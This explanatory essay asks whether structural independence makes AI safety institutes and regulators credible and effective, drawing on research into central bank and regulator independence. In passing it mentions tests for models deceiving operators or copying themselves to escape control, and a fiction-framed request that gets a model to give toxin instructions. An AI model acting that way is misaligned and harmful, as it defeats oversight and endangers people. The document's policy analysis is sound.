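# Does Structural Independence Make AI Safety Bodies More Credible and Effective?

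## What AI safety bodies are and what they can be independent of

AI safety bodies are organisations that test advanced AI models, set standards for them or enforce rules on the companies that build them. The British government opened the first state-backed one in November 2023. The United States announced a counterpart the same week, and the European Commission set up its AI Office a few months later. Other governments have followed, and in autumn 2026 three of the largest AI companies were planning a body of their own.

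Governments created AI safety bodies because they knew too little about the most capable models. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the UK's institute, says that most testing of these models took place inside the companies, and that nobody outside could verify the results. An outside tester helps only if people believe its reports, and they have some reason to doubt them if the tester answers to a minister who wants AI investment or depends on funding from the companies it tests. The usual remedy is structural independence, which means that lawmakers design a body's legal status, appointments, funding and powers to protect it from outside influence.

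Scholars have studied structural independence for decades in central banks, competition authorities, and telephone and electricity regulators. AI safety bodies are about three years old, and most evidence about their independence comes from founding documents, official web pages and press reports.

### Institutes, regulators and self-regulatory bodies

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to compel or punish companies. The British institute, for example, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, was set up to test models, do basic research on safety, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. It planned early tests in four areas: how far a model helps someone attack computer networks or acquire weapons; what effects it has on society, such as manipulation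 and bias; whether its safeguards hold under attack; and whether it has abilities that might let it escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. Such tests are called pre-deployment testing when outsiders run them before a company releases the model.

The institute does not control what happens after a test, so a company can release a model despite an unfavorable finding. The UK government wrote that the institute "is not a regulator", that companies would share information voluntarily, and that the institute would neither certify a system as safe nor take responsibility for release decisions.

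The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government. The centre signs voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests for what NIST calls demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and assesses the systems of foreign adversaries. It also guards American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary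 regulation" by foreign governments, an unusual task for a testing laboratory. Its other main product is guidance, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft advice about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from using an AI system.

A regulator, by contrast, is a public body with legal power to demand information, issue orders or impose penalties. The main AI examples are European, and their powers come from the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, supervises the makers of general-purpose models, the large models that serve many different uses. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. National authorities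 police most other AI products and uses in their own countries. The AI Office does some of the same testing as the British and American institutes, but companies can't decline to take part. In the United States, Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release.

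A self-regulatory body is an industry-funded organisation that sets and applies rules for its own members, with or without a public supervisor. People in the AI debate constantly cite the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes FINRA as industry-funded and subject to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar arrangement for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, calling for a federally overseen body that industry would mostly pay for. By September, however, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to launch a standards body without government oversight, as The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group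 Takes Shape*.

The main examples differ most in what they can force a company to do.

| Body | Parent department | Legal powers over AI companies | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None under its founding paper; companies cooperate voluntarily | UK government |
| US centre (AI Safety Institute, then CAISI, now CAISSI) | Department of Commerce, through NIST | None; voluntary agreements | US federal government |
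| EU AI Office | European Commission | Demands for information, model evaluations, orders to fix or withdraw a model, fines (all formally powers of the Commission) | EU budget |
| National authorities under the EU AI Act | Varies: a ministry, an agency or an existing regulator | Inspections, corrective orders and fines for AI systems on the national market | Member states, which must provide adequate resources |
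| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic) | None | No legal powers; its founders have not set out how it would enforce its standards | Industry, under Hassabis's original proposal |

In the EU, a body can have strong legal powers over AI without being structurally independent. The AI Office, which has the strongest powers over the largest models, is part of the European Commission and has no separate legal existence. The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but it lets each country decide where to place those authorities. Italy gave the market-surveillance task to its cybersecurity agency, which answers to the prime minister's office. Spain created a new agency and attached it to a ministry.

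### Independence from politicians and independence from companies

A body described as independent may be independent of politicians, companies, or both. Politicians influence a body by choosing and dismissing its head, setting its budget, and telling it what to examine or leave alone. Companies may influence it by funding it, hiring its staff, or controlling the models and technical information it can't work without. Protecting a body from political influence does little to protect it from company influence, and vice versa.

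The British institute has some distance from AI companies but little from ministers, and the planned American standards authority would have the reverse. The UK government promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", but the secretary of state who presented the paper containing that promise to Parliament ran the department that would house and fund the institute. No minister or official would supervise the American authority. However, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies whose models its standards would cover are designing it, and that their working group has been considering candidates for chief executive.

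Even the British institute is not fully independent of the companies. It sees unreleased models because companies agree to show them, and the ability to refuse gives a company some influence over the institute, even if the company never refuses.

Capture is entrenched company influence that consistently shifts a public body's decisions away from the public interest and towards the interests of those it oversees. One lenient decision is not capture, and neither is frequent agreement with industry, since the industry may be right. Critics can allege capture much more easily than they can prove it, because proof requires some idea of what the body would have decided without the pressure. The term also fits self-regulatory bodies badly, because companies control them from the start. For these bodies, the better question is whether anything moves their decisions back towards the public interest.

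Companies can also influence a safety body through politicians. The Associated Press reporter Garance Burke, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that critics of closer ties between CAISSI and the White House fear political interference in decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons. They also fear that the centre's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry. If they are right, a rule that bars company money would not help much, because the pressure would come from the centre's own government. Others told Burke that closer ties might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

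### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence is the degree of independence written into a body's founding law and rules. Anyone can look up who appoints the head and for how long, on what grounds the head can be dismissed, who sets the budget, and whether a minister may give the body instructions.

De facto independence is the degree to which a body makes decisions in practice without interference from politicians or the companies it oversees. It is visible only in what the body does, for instance when it publishes a result that its minister would have preferred to withhold.

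Researchers have built indices for both, and a body can rank high on one and low on the other. The US centre has little formal independence. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* places it "within NIST at the Department of Commerce", so at least two layers of management separate the centre's head from the president. The centre also had no law of its own in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to put it into statute and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

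In practice the centre seems to have moved even closer to the president. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials of the centre to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. All these sources are anonymous, so some details may be wrong, but both accounts describe closer ties to the White House. The centre would formally remain in the Commerce Department.

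The Associated Press called CAISSI "an independent division of the Commerce Department" in the same sentence that described the new reporting line. In American usage, an "independent agency" is normally outside the cabinet departments, but CAISSI is inside one. The label makes sense if it means that the centre is separate from the AI companies, but it is wrong as a description of the centre's relation to politicians.

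### Credible to whom, effective at what

A body is credible to an audience when that audience believes its findings and is willing to act on them without redoing the work. An AI safety body has at least three audiences with different concerns.

Companies want to know that testers are competent, will protect trade secrets and will treat rivals the same way. Where testing is voluntary, a body that fails to convince them may have no models to test. The planned standards authority already faces such doubts from outside its founding group. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). His complaint is about who writes the rules, so better tests would not resolve it.

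The public mostly can't judge the tests that AI safety bodies run, so people have to go by what they can see: who funds the body, who makes its appointments, and whether it ever publishes unfavorable results.

Allied governments have their own technical staff and can check more. They need to decide whether to rely on another country's results or repeat the tests at home. The UK government planned to share its institute's findings with other countries where the models would be used. An ally that receives findings from CAISI might notice that the centre's duties include resisting foreign regulation of American technology, and wonder whether it would receive the full results when they were unfavourable to an American company.

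One design feature can therefore raise a body's credibility with one audience and lower it with another. The centre's role as "industry's primary point of contact" probably reassures developers about handing over their models, but it is unlikely to reassure someone who suspects the centre of being too close to those developers. Credibility is also separate from accuracy, because people's trust in a body may not match how careful its work is.

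Effectiveness covers three results that are best counted separately: flaws found, flaws fixed and rules enforced. Testers find a flaw when, for example, they discover that a model will give instructions for making a toxin if the user phrases the request as fiction. The flaw is fixed if the company changes the model or its safeguards so that the trick stops working. A rule is enforced when a company that breaks a legal duty, such as by refusing to hand over its test results, has to comply or pay a penalty. An institute can find flaws with its own staff if it has access to the model, but it needs the company's cooperation to get them fixed and has no rules to enforce. A regulator can achieve all three results, at least in principle. The planned standards authority could make its members' promises binding by contract, but its founders have not said whether it will.

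All three counts are hard to interpret. A regulator that imposes few fines may be timid, or the companies may be obeying the law. An institute that reports few flaws may have tested safe models, or it may have had too little time, access or money to find the flaws. According to ABC News, CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A difference that large could easily affect how many flaws each finds, even if the two were equally independent.

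## Why governments hand decisions to bodies they do not control

Governments normally keep control of the agencies they create. Ministers choose a head who shares their aims, then check what the agency does. With an independent body, they deliberately give up much of that control. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi, 2005) calls this a paradox, because people who delegate a task are usually advised to monitor whoever does it. Scholars have two main explanations. A government may want people to believe a promise that they would otherwise expect it to break, or it may want to stop the next government from undoing its policy.

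The evidence on both comes from central banks and from European regulators in fields such as electricity, telephones and food safety, so it applies to AI bodies only by analogy.

### Promises that nobody believes

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a sensible, well-meaning government can make a promise that everyone knows it will break. Suppose it does not want people to build houses on a flood plain, and announces that it will never pay for dams there. If people believed the announcement, they would build somewhere else. But they can see that once the houses are standing, the government would rather protect them than let them flood. So they build on the flood plain, and the government pays for the dams.

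Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, the public gains if everyone may copy it, so a government free to do so would cancel the patent. Inventors who expected that would not bother to invent.

The argument has four premises:

1. The result that a government wants depends on what other people do before it acts.
2. Those people decide by predicting what the government will do, whatever it has announced.
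3. Once they have acted, the government does better by departing from its announcement.
4. Nothing makes that departure costly.

If all four are true, the announcement changes nobody's behaviour, and the government gets a worse result than if it had bound itself in advance. It lacks a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because the promiser has made breaking it damaging to itself or impossible. Kydland and Prescott wrote that the case for taking discretion away from policymakers is "not that they are stupid or evil". Even a policymaker who picks the best action at every moment gets bad results, because people anticipate those choices.

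Their most influential example was inflation. Unemployment *u* falls below its normal rate *u\** only when inflation *π* turns out higher than the rate *πᵉ* that people expected when they agreed their wages:

*u = u\* − α(π − πᵉ)*

The government would like unemployment to be lower than normal, at *ku\** with *k* below 1. It also dislikes inflation, to which it gives a weight *γ*, and the loss from missing either aim grows with the square of the miss. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written for their Nobel prize, derives the inflation rate that follows when workers foresee all this:

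*π = α(1 − k)u\*/γ*

As a made-up example, if normal unemployment is 6 per cent, the government's target is 4 per cent, *α* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.2, inflation is 5 per cent. Unemployment stays at 6 per cent because workers expected the inflation and bargained for higher wages. If *γ* were 1, inflation would be only 1 per cent, and unemployment would still be 6 per cent. A government that cares less about inflation therefore gets higher inflation without creating any extra jobs.

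Kydland and Prescott wanted to solve the problem with simple rules that are slow to change, rather than with independent agencies. They suggested that Congress might pass monetary and tax rules that took effect only after two years. But simple rules can't adjust to events that nobody foresaw. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff turned the argument for rules into one for independent bodies. He proposed handing the decision to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, which in the formula means someone with a higher *γ*. People expect low inflation because they know what the banker wants, and the banker can still react to a crisis.

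### An illustration with an AI company

The same reasoning applies to a rule that bars companies from releasing an AI model until it passes a safety test. The numbers here are invented.

A company can spend 3 on making its model safe, and the model will then pass the test. Otherwise the model will fail, and the delay will cost the company 10 if the regulator applies the rule. If the company puts the chance of that at *p*, skipping the safety work costs it 10*p* on average, so it spends the 3 only if *p* is above 30 per cent. If an unsafe model had an even chance of passing anyway, *p* would have to be above 60 per cent.

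Now suppose a minister decides whether to apply the rule. The minister gains 6 from any release, through investment, jobs and good headlines, and counts the expected harm from an unsafe model as 4.

| What happens | Minister's gain from release | Expected harm | Minister's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company spends, model passes and goes on sale | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Company does not spend, minister waives the rule | 6 | 4 | 2 |
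| Company does not spend, minister blocks the release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the company decides, the minister has good reason to promise strict enforcement, because a safe release is worth the most to the minister. But once a model has failed, waiving the rule is worth 2 to the minister and applying it is worth nothing. The company can foresee this, so it estimates *p* to be near zero and keeps its payoff of 3.

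An official who counts the harm but gains nothing from the release would block the model, because releasing it means a loss of 4 and blocking it means zero. If that official has the final word, *p* rises to nearly 100 per cent and the company does the safety work. The model then passes without the official having to block anything. The minister gets 6 instead of 2, so ministers can gain by giving a decision away.

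This has a drawback when tests are imperfect. If a careful company's model fails because of a faulty test, the official will hold it back even when its benefits to the public outweigh its risks. Similarly, Rogoff's central banker, who cares a great deal about inflation, may do too little about a recession.

### From money to regulation

In the 1990s the political scientist Giandomenico Majone applied the argument to regulation, where the standard case is a privatised telephone or electricity industry. A government promises favourable rules so that private firms will build networks. Once a firm has built a network, it can't move it elsewhere, and the government may be tempted to raise taxes or change the rules. Investors who expect this withhold their money. New entrants also worry that ministers will favour the former state monopoly. An independent regulator is supposed to ease both fears.

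Majone thought governments had this problem in every kind of regulation. Gilardi expected it to be weaker in regulation meant to protect consumers, because there the government is not trying to attract investment. He tested this on 106 regulators in 17 West European countries, scoring each from 0 to 1 on how much independence its founding rules gave it. Allowing for differences between the countries' political systems, telephone and electricity regulators scored about 0.32 higher than regulators of medicines, food safety and the environment. Financial and competition regulators scored about 0.22 higher than that same group.

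That ordering fits the credibility argument, but the argument can't explain some exceptions. Sweden's medicines regulator scored 0.69 and Spain's electricity regulator 0.44. Gilardi suggests that politicians may sometimes grant independence so that someone else takes the blame when regulation fails. He also points out that his results concern why governments create independent regulators, not whether doing so makes people more likely to believe a government's promises.

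### Binding the next government

The rival explanation is that governments make agencies independent to protect them from the governments that replace them after an election. The political scientist Terry Moe wrote in 1990 that whatever today's authorities create "stands to be subverted or perhaps completely destroyed" by tomorrow's (quoted in Gilardi 2007, *The Same, But Different*). A government can protect its agency by putting it beyond the reach of politicians, but it then gives up its own control as well.

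The value of that bargain depends on how soon the government expects to return to office. Rui de Figueiredo, who turned Moe's argument into a formal model, concluded that the parties most likely to insulate an agency are weak parties that happen to be in power and expect a long spell in opposition afterwards. By one account, Britain's Conservatives under Margaret Thatcher favoured an independent telephone regulator partly because they did not want a later Labour government to control it.

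Gilardi (2005) tested whether governments make regulators independent only to make their promises credible or also to bind their successors. He measured each country's replacement risk, the likelihood between 1960 and 2000 that a government would be replaced by one with different preferences. If credibility were the only motive, independence should keep rising with replacement risk, because promises are less believable when governments change more often. If governments also want to bind their successors, independence should rise and then fall, because a party that expects to return to power soon would mostly be binding itself. Gilardi found that independence rises and then falls. His estimates imply that regulators in a country with fairly high replacement risk score about 0.25 higher on independence than those in Austria, where the risk was lowest, and that the score then drops by about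 0.06 at the level of France, where the risk was highest. He had to use forty-year averages, so he could not measure how much a government feared being replaced in the year it set up a regulator.

Central banks don't fit the pattern. Gilardi compared them with regulators and found that central banks were more independent in countries where governments faced less risk of replacement. Regulators were less independent in countries with many veto players (parties or chambers that must consent to a change of policy), perhaps because policy was already hard to change, while central banks were more independent in those countries. He called this a puzzle and concluded that existing theories were seriously incomplete.

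An independent body should be judged partly by why the government made it independent. A government that wants to be believed will protect the body so that it keeps the promise it was set up to keep, while one that wants to bind its successors will protect its own priorities, good or bad. If Congress gave the American AI testing centre its own statute, the centre would be harder to abolish or redirect, but depending on how Congress wrote it, the statute could also fix in place duties such as resisting foreign regulation of American technology.

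### Do independent central banks keep inflation down?

Economists have tested the credibility argument most thoroughly on central banks. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared central bank independence with economic performance in sixteen members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It used average inflation for 1955 to 1988, according to Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*. Countries whose politicians controlled the central bank tended to have higher and more variable inflation, but there was little sign that political control affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates. This roughly matches the theory, which predicts that independence lowers inflation without reducing employment.

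The comparison covered only sixteen countries, and it had other problems. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* objects that some studies of this kind mix years of fixed and floating exchange rates, although central banks perform very differently under the two systems. The Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* points out that Japan's central bank was among the least independent in law, yet delivered stable prices until the 1990s.

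The economist Bennett McCallum raised a more basic objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). If a government can't be trusted to keep a promise about inflation, he argued, it can't be trusted to keep a promise to leave the central bank alone. Contracts between the government and the central bank, he wrote, "merely relocate" the problem. He also doubted that the problem was as bad as economists thought, since a central bank can respond to recessions without letting average inflation rise.

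In the AI illustration, McCallum's objection is that the minister can take the decision back on the day a model fails. Doing so is worth 2 to the minister, but the minister will leave the official alone if passing a new law or publicly overruling the official would do more than 2 in political damage. The company will do the safety work as long as it thinks the chance of an override is below 70 per cent.

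Later research on central banks supports this answer to McCallum. Philip Keefer and David Stasavage found that independence lowered inflation only in countries with fairly strong checks and balances, where a government can't easily change the central bank's status. Susanne Lohmann found that Germany's Bundesbank gave way to political pressure more readily when the politicians who could together curb its independence were closer to agreement. Gilardi cites both studies, which suggest that delegation moves the problem but may make it harder for a government to break its word.

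Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, offered a different explanation for the link between central bank independence and low inflation. He argued that banks and other financial firms dislike inflation and, where they are politically strong, secure an independent central bank and defend it when it raises interest rates. Their political strength would then cause both the independence and the low inflation. He measured the financial sector's strength with an index based on whether banks may also deal in securities or insurance, whether an agency other than the central bank supervises them, whether the country is federal, and how many parties divide its parliament. He applied the index to 17 OECD countries from 1950 to 1989.

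A one-standard-deviation increase in the index was associated with annual inflation about 1.3 percentage points lower. The index also predicted how independent the central bank was. Once Posen accounted for the index, legal independence did not help predict inflation, and the same was true in a wider sample that included developing countries. These are correlations, and Posen assumed the direction of causation because he found the reverse hard to imagine. A federal constitution makes independence harder to revoke, so the index may partly measure the checks and balances that Keefer and Stasavage consider essential.

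Posen mentions another finding that is harder to reconcile with the theory. If people believe an independent central bank's promise to lower inflation, they should quickly accept smaller wage rises, and fewer jobs should be lost as inflation falls. Several studies found that these job losses were at least as large in countries with independent central banks as elsewhere, and possibly larger. Independence may have reduced inflation there because the banks were willing to be tough, whether or not anyone believed their promises.

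Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, pooled 59 studies to test the original result. They found clear publication bias, which skewed the published evidence, but also a genuine effect of independence on inflation after allowing for that bias. The working-paper version adds that studies comparing only independence and inflation leave out other causes that matter. Overall, independent central banks probably hold inflation down, most reliably where politicians would face consequences for interfering. The evidence that they do it by being believed is weaker.

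### Which AI bodies the argument fits

The argument fits a regulator that can block a release. A company decides how much to spend on safety before the regulator sees the finished model, so it has to guess how strict the regulator will be. By the time a model fails, the company has spent its money and politicians may badly want the release. In the EU, where the AI Office acts for the European Commission, companies have to predict what the Commission will do. Companies would have to make a similar prediction about the American agency that Dario Amodei wants, and it would depend on who could overrule the agency's head.

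Safety regulation differs from the older cases because governments feel less pressure to make the rules credible. An electricity company that fears the government will be harsher than it promised may refuse to invest until someone reassures it, but an AI company that expects a safety rule to go unenforced has no reason to object. This weaker pressure may be why Gilardi found less independence among regulators of medicines, food and the environment. AI companies do share one fear with electricity companies. Data centres are expensive and hard to move, so their owners might worry that a minister would use safety powers to punish them or help a rival. An independent regulator could reassure them.

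If Posen is right, an AI regulator would also need powerful supporters. Central banks have the support of the financial sector, which has its own reasons to want low inflation. The best-organised group with a stake in an AI regulator's work would be the companies whose products it could block. Some of them might still defend it, since a company that has paid for safety work has reason to want its competitors held to the same rule.

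A broken promise about AI may also be harder to spot than one about inflation. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that everyone would notice when a policymaker departed from them, and inflation figures are public. Whether a model's safeguards are adequate is a matter of judgment, so a regulator under pressure could quietly approve safeguards it would otherwise reject.

An institute that only reports makes no threats, so the argument does not directly apply to it. It needs people to believe its findings, and they may discount a favourable one if they suspect that a minister would have suppressed a bad one. Central bank studies don't address that doubt. The commitment problem returns only when an institute makes promises, such as a promise to publish every result, which becomes harder to keep once a result is embarrassing.

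An institute's independence can still affect what companies do if a regulator relies on its tests. Suppose the company in the illustration sees a 50 per cent chance that the institute would report a failure honestly, and a 50 per cent chance that the regulator would then act. The chance of a delay is 25 per cent, which is too low for the company to spend the 3. If the regulator were fully independent and so certain to act, the chance would rise to 50 per cent, and the company would spend it. But if the chance of an honest report were below 30 per cent, the company would not spend the 3 even if the regulator were certain to act.

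## Measuring independence in law and in practice

A score such as the 0.69 that Gilardi gave Sweden's medicines regulator depends on choices about which legal rules matter and how much each one counts. Other scholars have chosen differently, which changes one of his main findings. De facto independence is harder to measure than legal independence, because political pressure on a regulator often leaves no public record. Research on both kinds of independence has studied older regulators, mostly in Western Europe.

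### From a statute to a number

Gilardi sent questionnaires to officials at the regulators and asked only about procedures written into their statutes. He sorted the questions into five groups and scored each answer between 0 and 1, with higher scores for rules that leave politicians less control.

| Group | Questions |
|---|---|
| Head of the agency | Length of term; who appoints; grounds for dismissal; whether the head may hold other government posts; whether the term is renewable; whether the head must be independent |
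| Management board | The same six questions, asked about board members |
| Relations with government and parliament | Whether the law declares the agency independent; its duties towards the government; its duties towards parliament; who, apart from a court, can overturn its decisions |
| Finance and organisation | Source of the budget; who controls the budget; who decides the internal organisation; who is in charge of staffing |
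| Powers | Whether the agency regulates alone, shares the task or only gives advice |

The head's term scores 1 if it is longer than eight years, 0.8 if it is six to eight years, 0.6 if five, 0.4 if four, 0.2 if shorter, and 0 if there is no fixed term. Dismissal scores 1 if the law makes it impossible, 0.67 if politicians can dismiss the head only for reasons unrelated to policy, 0.33 if the law has no rule on it, and 0 if whoever appointed the head can dismiss them at will.

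The answers in each group are then averaged, and each group counts for a fifth of the total. Suppose a parliament appoints an agency's head (0.5) for a five-year term (0.6), renewable once (0.5). The law requires the head to be independent (1), bars other government posts (1) and allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.67). These six values average 0.71, which adds 0.14 to the agency's total.

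This arithmetic gives some questions far more weight than others. The group on powers has only one question, so an agency that goes from adviser to sole regulator gains 0.20, while one whose head can no longer be dismissed at will gains about 0.02.

No regulator in the data scored above 0.83. About a fifth scored 0 because there was no separate agency and a ministry did the regulating.

### What belongs in the score

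In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* (2012), the political scientists Hanretty and Koop object to counting an agency's powers as independence. An agency with many powers may have to follow a minister's orders on all of them, while one with few may be free to use them as it chooses. Researchers who combine powers and independence in one measure can't tell which of them led to good results.

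They also reject the usual way of coding laws that have no rule on a question. If a law doesn't say whether board members may hold other government posts, Gilardi codes it as if they may, but legislators may have thought the ban too obvious to write down. They are not convinced that a head chosen by parliament is more independent than one chosen by ministers, since the cabinet often has a parliamentary majority. They also see little reason to give every group the same weight or to space the scores for each answer evenly. For example, allowing a second reappointment may do little extra harm to independence, because many heads would want to retire or move on by then.

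Their alternative comes from educational testing. Examiners can work out from the pattern of answers which questions are hard and which ones fail to separate strong candidates from weak ones. Hanretty and Koop treat agencies as the candidates and legal provisions as the questions. For each agency and question, they write:

*x = α + βθ + ε*

Here *θ* is the agency's formal independence, *β* is how closely answers to that question follow *θ*, *α* sets the question's difficulty, and *ε* is random error. The agency's answer moves up a category each time *x* passes a threshold. The model estimates the thresholds, so they need not be evenly spaced. Nobody can observe *θ* directly, so the model estimates it from what the answers have in common.

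The *RSCAS Regulatory Agencies Report 2009* (2009) presents a survey of 502 regulators in the same seven fields as Gilardi, of which 175 replied. A check against the statutes of twenty European competition authorities found that the replies were mostly accurate. Agencies in richer countries were more likely to answer, so the results may not hold in the poorest ones. The most common design the report describes is a head and board with renewable five-year terms, whom politicians can dismiss only for reasons unrelated to their decisions.

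Hanretty and Koop dropped four questions whose answers did not track the trait shared by the rest. These covered who appoints the head, who appoints the board, whether the agency has exclusive powers, and how it must report to parliament. For reporting, the relationship was the reverse of what was expected, since agencies with heavier duties to parliament tended to have more independence on the other questions. Among the remaining questions, those about the rules for the head and the board were the most informative, and a board member's term was the best single indicator.

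Here, an appointment rule is "unrelated" if governments that write strong protections into the rest of a law are no more likely to take appointments away from ministers. The rule could still affect how the agency behaves, for instance if ministers use it to appoint party allies, and the two scholars allow for that possibility. So although their result is a good reason to keep appointments out of a single score, it does not justify ignoring who makes them.

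The new scoring also weakens Gilardi's evidence that governments make regulators independent partly to bind their successors. When Hanretty and Koop rescored his raw data, independence rose with the risk of replacement, as the credibility argument alone would predict, and no longer fell where that risk was highest.

### Looking for independence in practice

*De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) compares the independence of 16 West European regulators in law and in practice. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) lists Maggetti's indicators of independence in practice. The indicators of independence from politicians include how often people move between politics and the agency, how often the two sides are in contact, how much politicians influence the agency's budget and internal organisation, and whether appointments are partisan. The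 indicators of independence from the regulated companies include how often people move between those companies and the agency, and whether the agency's budget is adequate.

Maggetti used fuzzy-set analysis, which scores each agency from 0 to 1 on how far it belongs to a category such as "independent in practice". Formal independence would be necessary for independence in practice if no agency scored higher in practice than on paper, and sufficient if none scored lower. He concluded that it is neither. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than their laws suggested. Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telephone regulator had strong legal protection but much less independence in practice.

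Other conditions seemed to matter more. Agencies tended to be more independent of politicians if they were older, or if they had strong legal protection in a political system with many veto players. The agencies most independent of companies took an active part in European networks of regulators, where they could find expertise and allies.

Such detailed indicators take a great deal of work to collect, which keeps the number of cases small. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, wanted a measure that they could apply to many agencies, and took one from research on central banks. They traced 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in 17 West European countries and calculated two figures for each regulator:

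- Turnover is 1 divided by the average number of years that a chief executive serves. If heads last five years on average, turnover is 0.20.
- Vulnerability is the share of changes of government after which the chief executive left within six months.

The score is 1 minus the average of the two figures, after both are put on a common scale. A regulator whose heads stay five years on average, and leave after one in five changes of government, would score about 0.57. The average regulator scores 1.

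The measure picks up some clear cases of interference. After the 2004 election in Greece, the new government replaced the whole board of the financial markets regulator. In Portugal, the government declined to reappoint the head of the competition authority, who had quarrelled with ministers over tough action against formerly state-owned utilities.

Hanretty and Koop measured formal independence with weights from their earlier model, which range from 0.13 for the source of the budget to 1.52 for a ban on the head holding other public posts. After controlling for the rule of law and the number of veto players, they found that regulators with more formal independence had more de facto independence, but the effect was modest. They estimated that moving a regulator from the bottom of the formal scale to the top would raise its de facto score by about 1, while the gap between the Greek financial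 regulator and BaFin was about 2.25. A difference in the rule of law like that between Spain and the United Kingdom had roughly twice the effect of a typical difference in formal independence.

Low turnover is an imperfect proxy for independence because a chief executive can also last a long time by never displeasing a minister. The two scholars looked at the 26 who had served for twelve years or more and found little sign of subservience, but their check is partly circular. They judged 18 of the 26 not to be subservient because their agencies had never lost a head soon after a change of government, which would also be true if the heads pleased every government. The link between turnover and formal independence is also somewhat fragile. When the scholars counted departures within nine or twelve months instead of six, it fell just short of statistical significance even by a lenient standard.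 Turnover among agency heads also doesn't show how much influence companies have.

Ingold, Varone and Stokman (2013), in *A social network-based approach to assess de facto independence of regulatory agencies*, asked the organisations around a regulator about it instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Each organisation names those that influence its decisions and those whose decisions it influences.
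2. Each organisation gets a reputation score, which is the share of respondents who consider it very important.
3. For the regulator, the researchers add its own reputation to the reputations of everyone who influences it. The others' share of that total is the constraint on the regulator.
4. They calculate the regulator's share in the decisions of each organisation that it influences, add these shares up to get its impact, and subtract the constraint.

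In one example, a regulator with a reputation of 0.8 faces three influential organisations with reputations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. These three hold 62 per cent of the total reputation of 2.1, so the constraint on the regulator is 0.62. Subtracting this from the regulator's impact of 0.75 gives a net independence of 0.13.

They tried the method on ComCom, Switzerland's telephone regulator, and received answers from 25 of the 31 organisations they approached.

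| Group | ComCom's impact on the group | The group's constraint on ComCom | Net independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected authorities | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Telephone companies | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Other regulators and courts | 0.25 | 0.28 | −0.03 |

The last row is the most useful because research on independence has mostly overlooked other regulators. Switzerland's competition authority blocked a merger between two telephone companies, although ComCom supported it.

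The study covers one regulator at one point in time and relies on people's perceptions. For example, four companies appeared to influence ComCom, but its secretary general explained that it was responding to their behaviour in the market, not to their opinions. Subtracting constraint from impact also counts power as independence again. If a regulator only passed a minister's orders on to telephone companies, its impact on them would still raise its independence score.

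### Why the studies seem to disagree

Maggetti found that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice, while Hanretty and Koop found that it helps. Both findings can be right, just as smoking greatly raises the risk of lung cancer without being necessary or sufficient for it. A few regulators like BaFin are enough to show that an agency can be independent without a strong law, but they provide little evidence about a stronger law's average effect.

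Sixteen agencies are also too few to estimate the average effect precisely. In Gilardi and Maggetti's data on 16 regulators, an increase of 1 in formal independence was associated with an increase of 0.37 in de facto independence, with a standard error of 0.43. This result is consistent with either no relationship or a one-to-one relationship.

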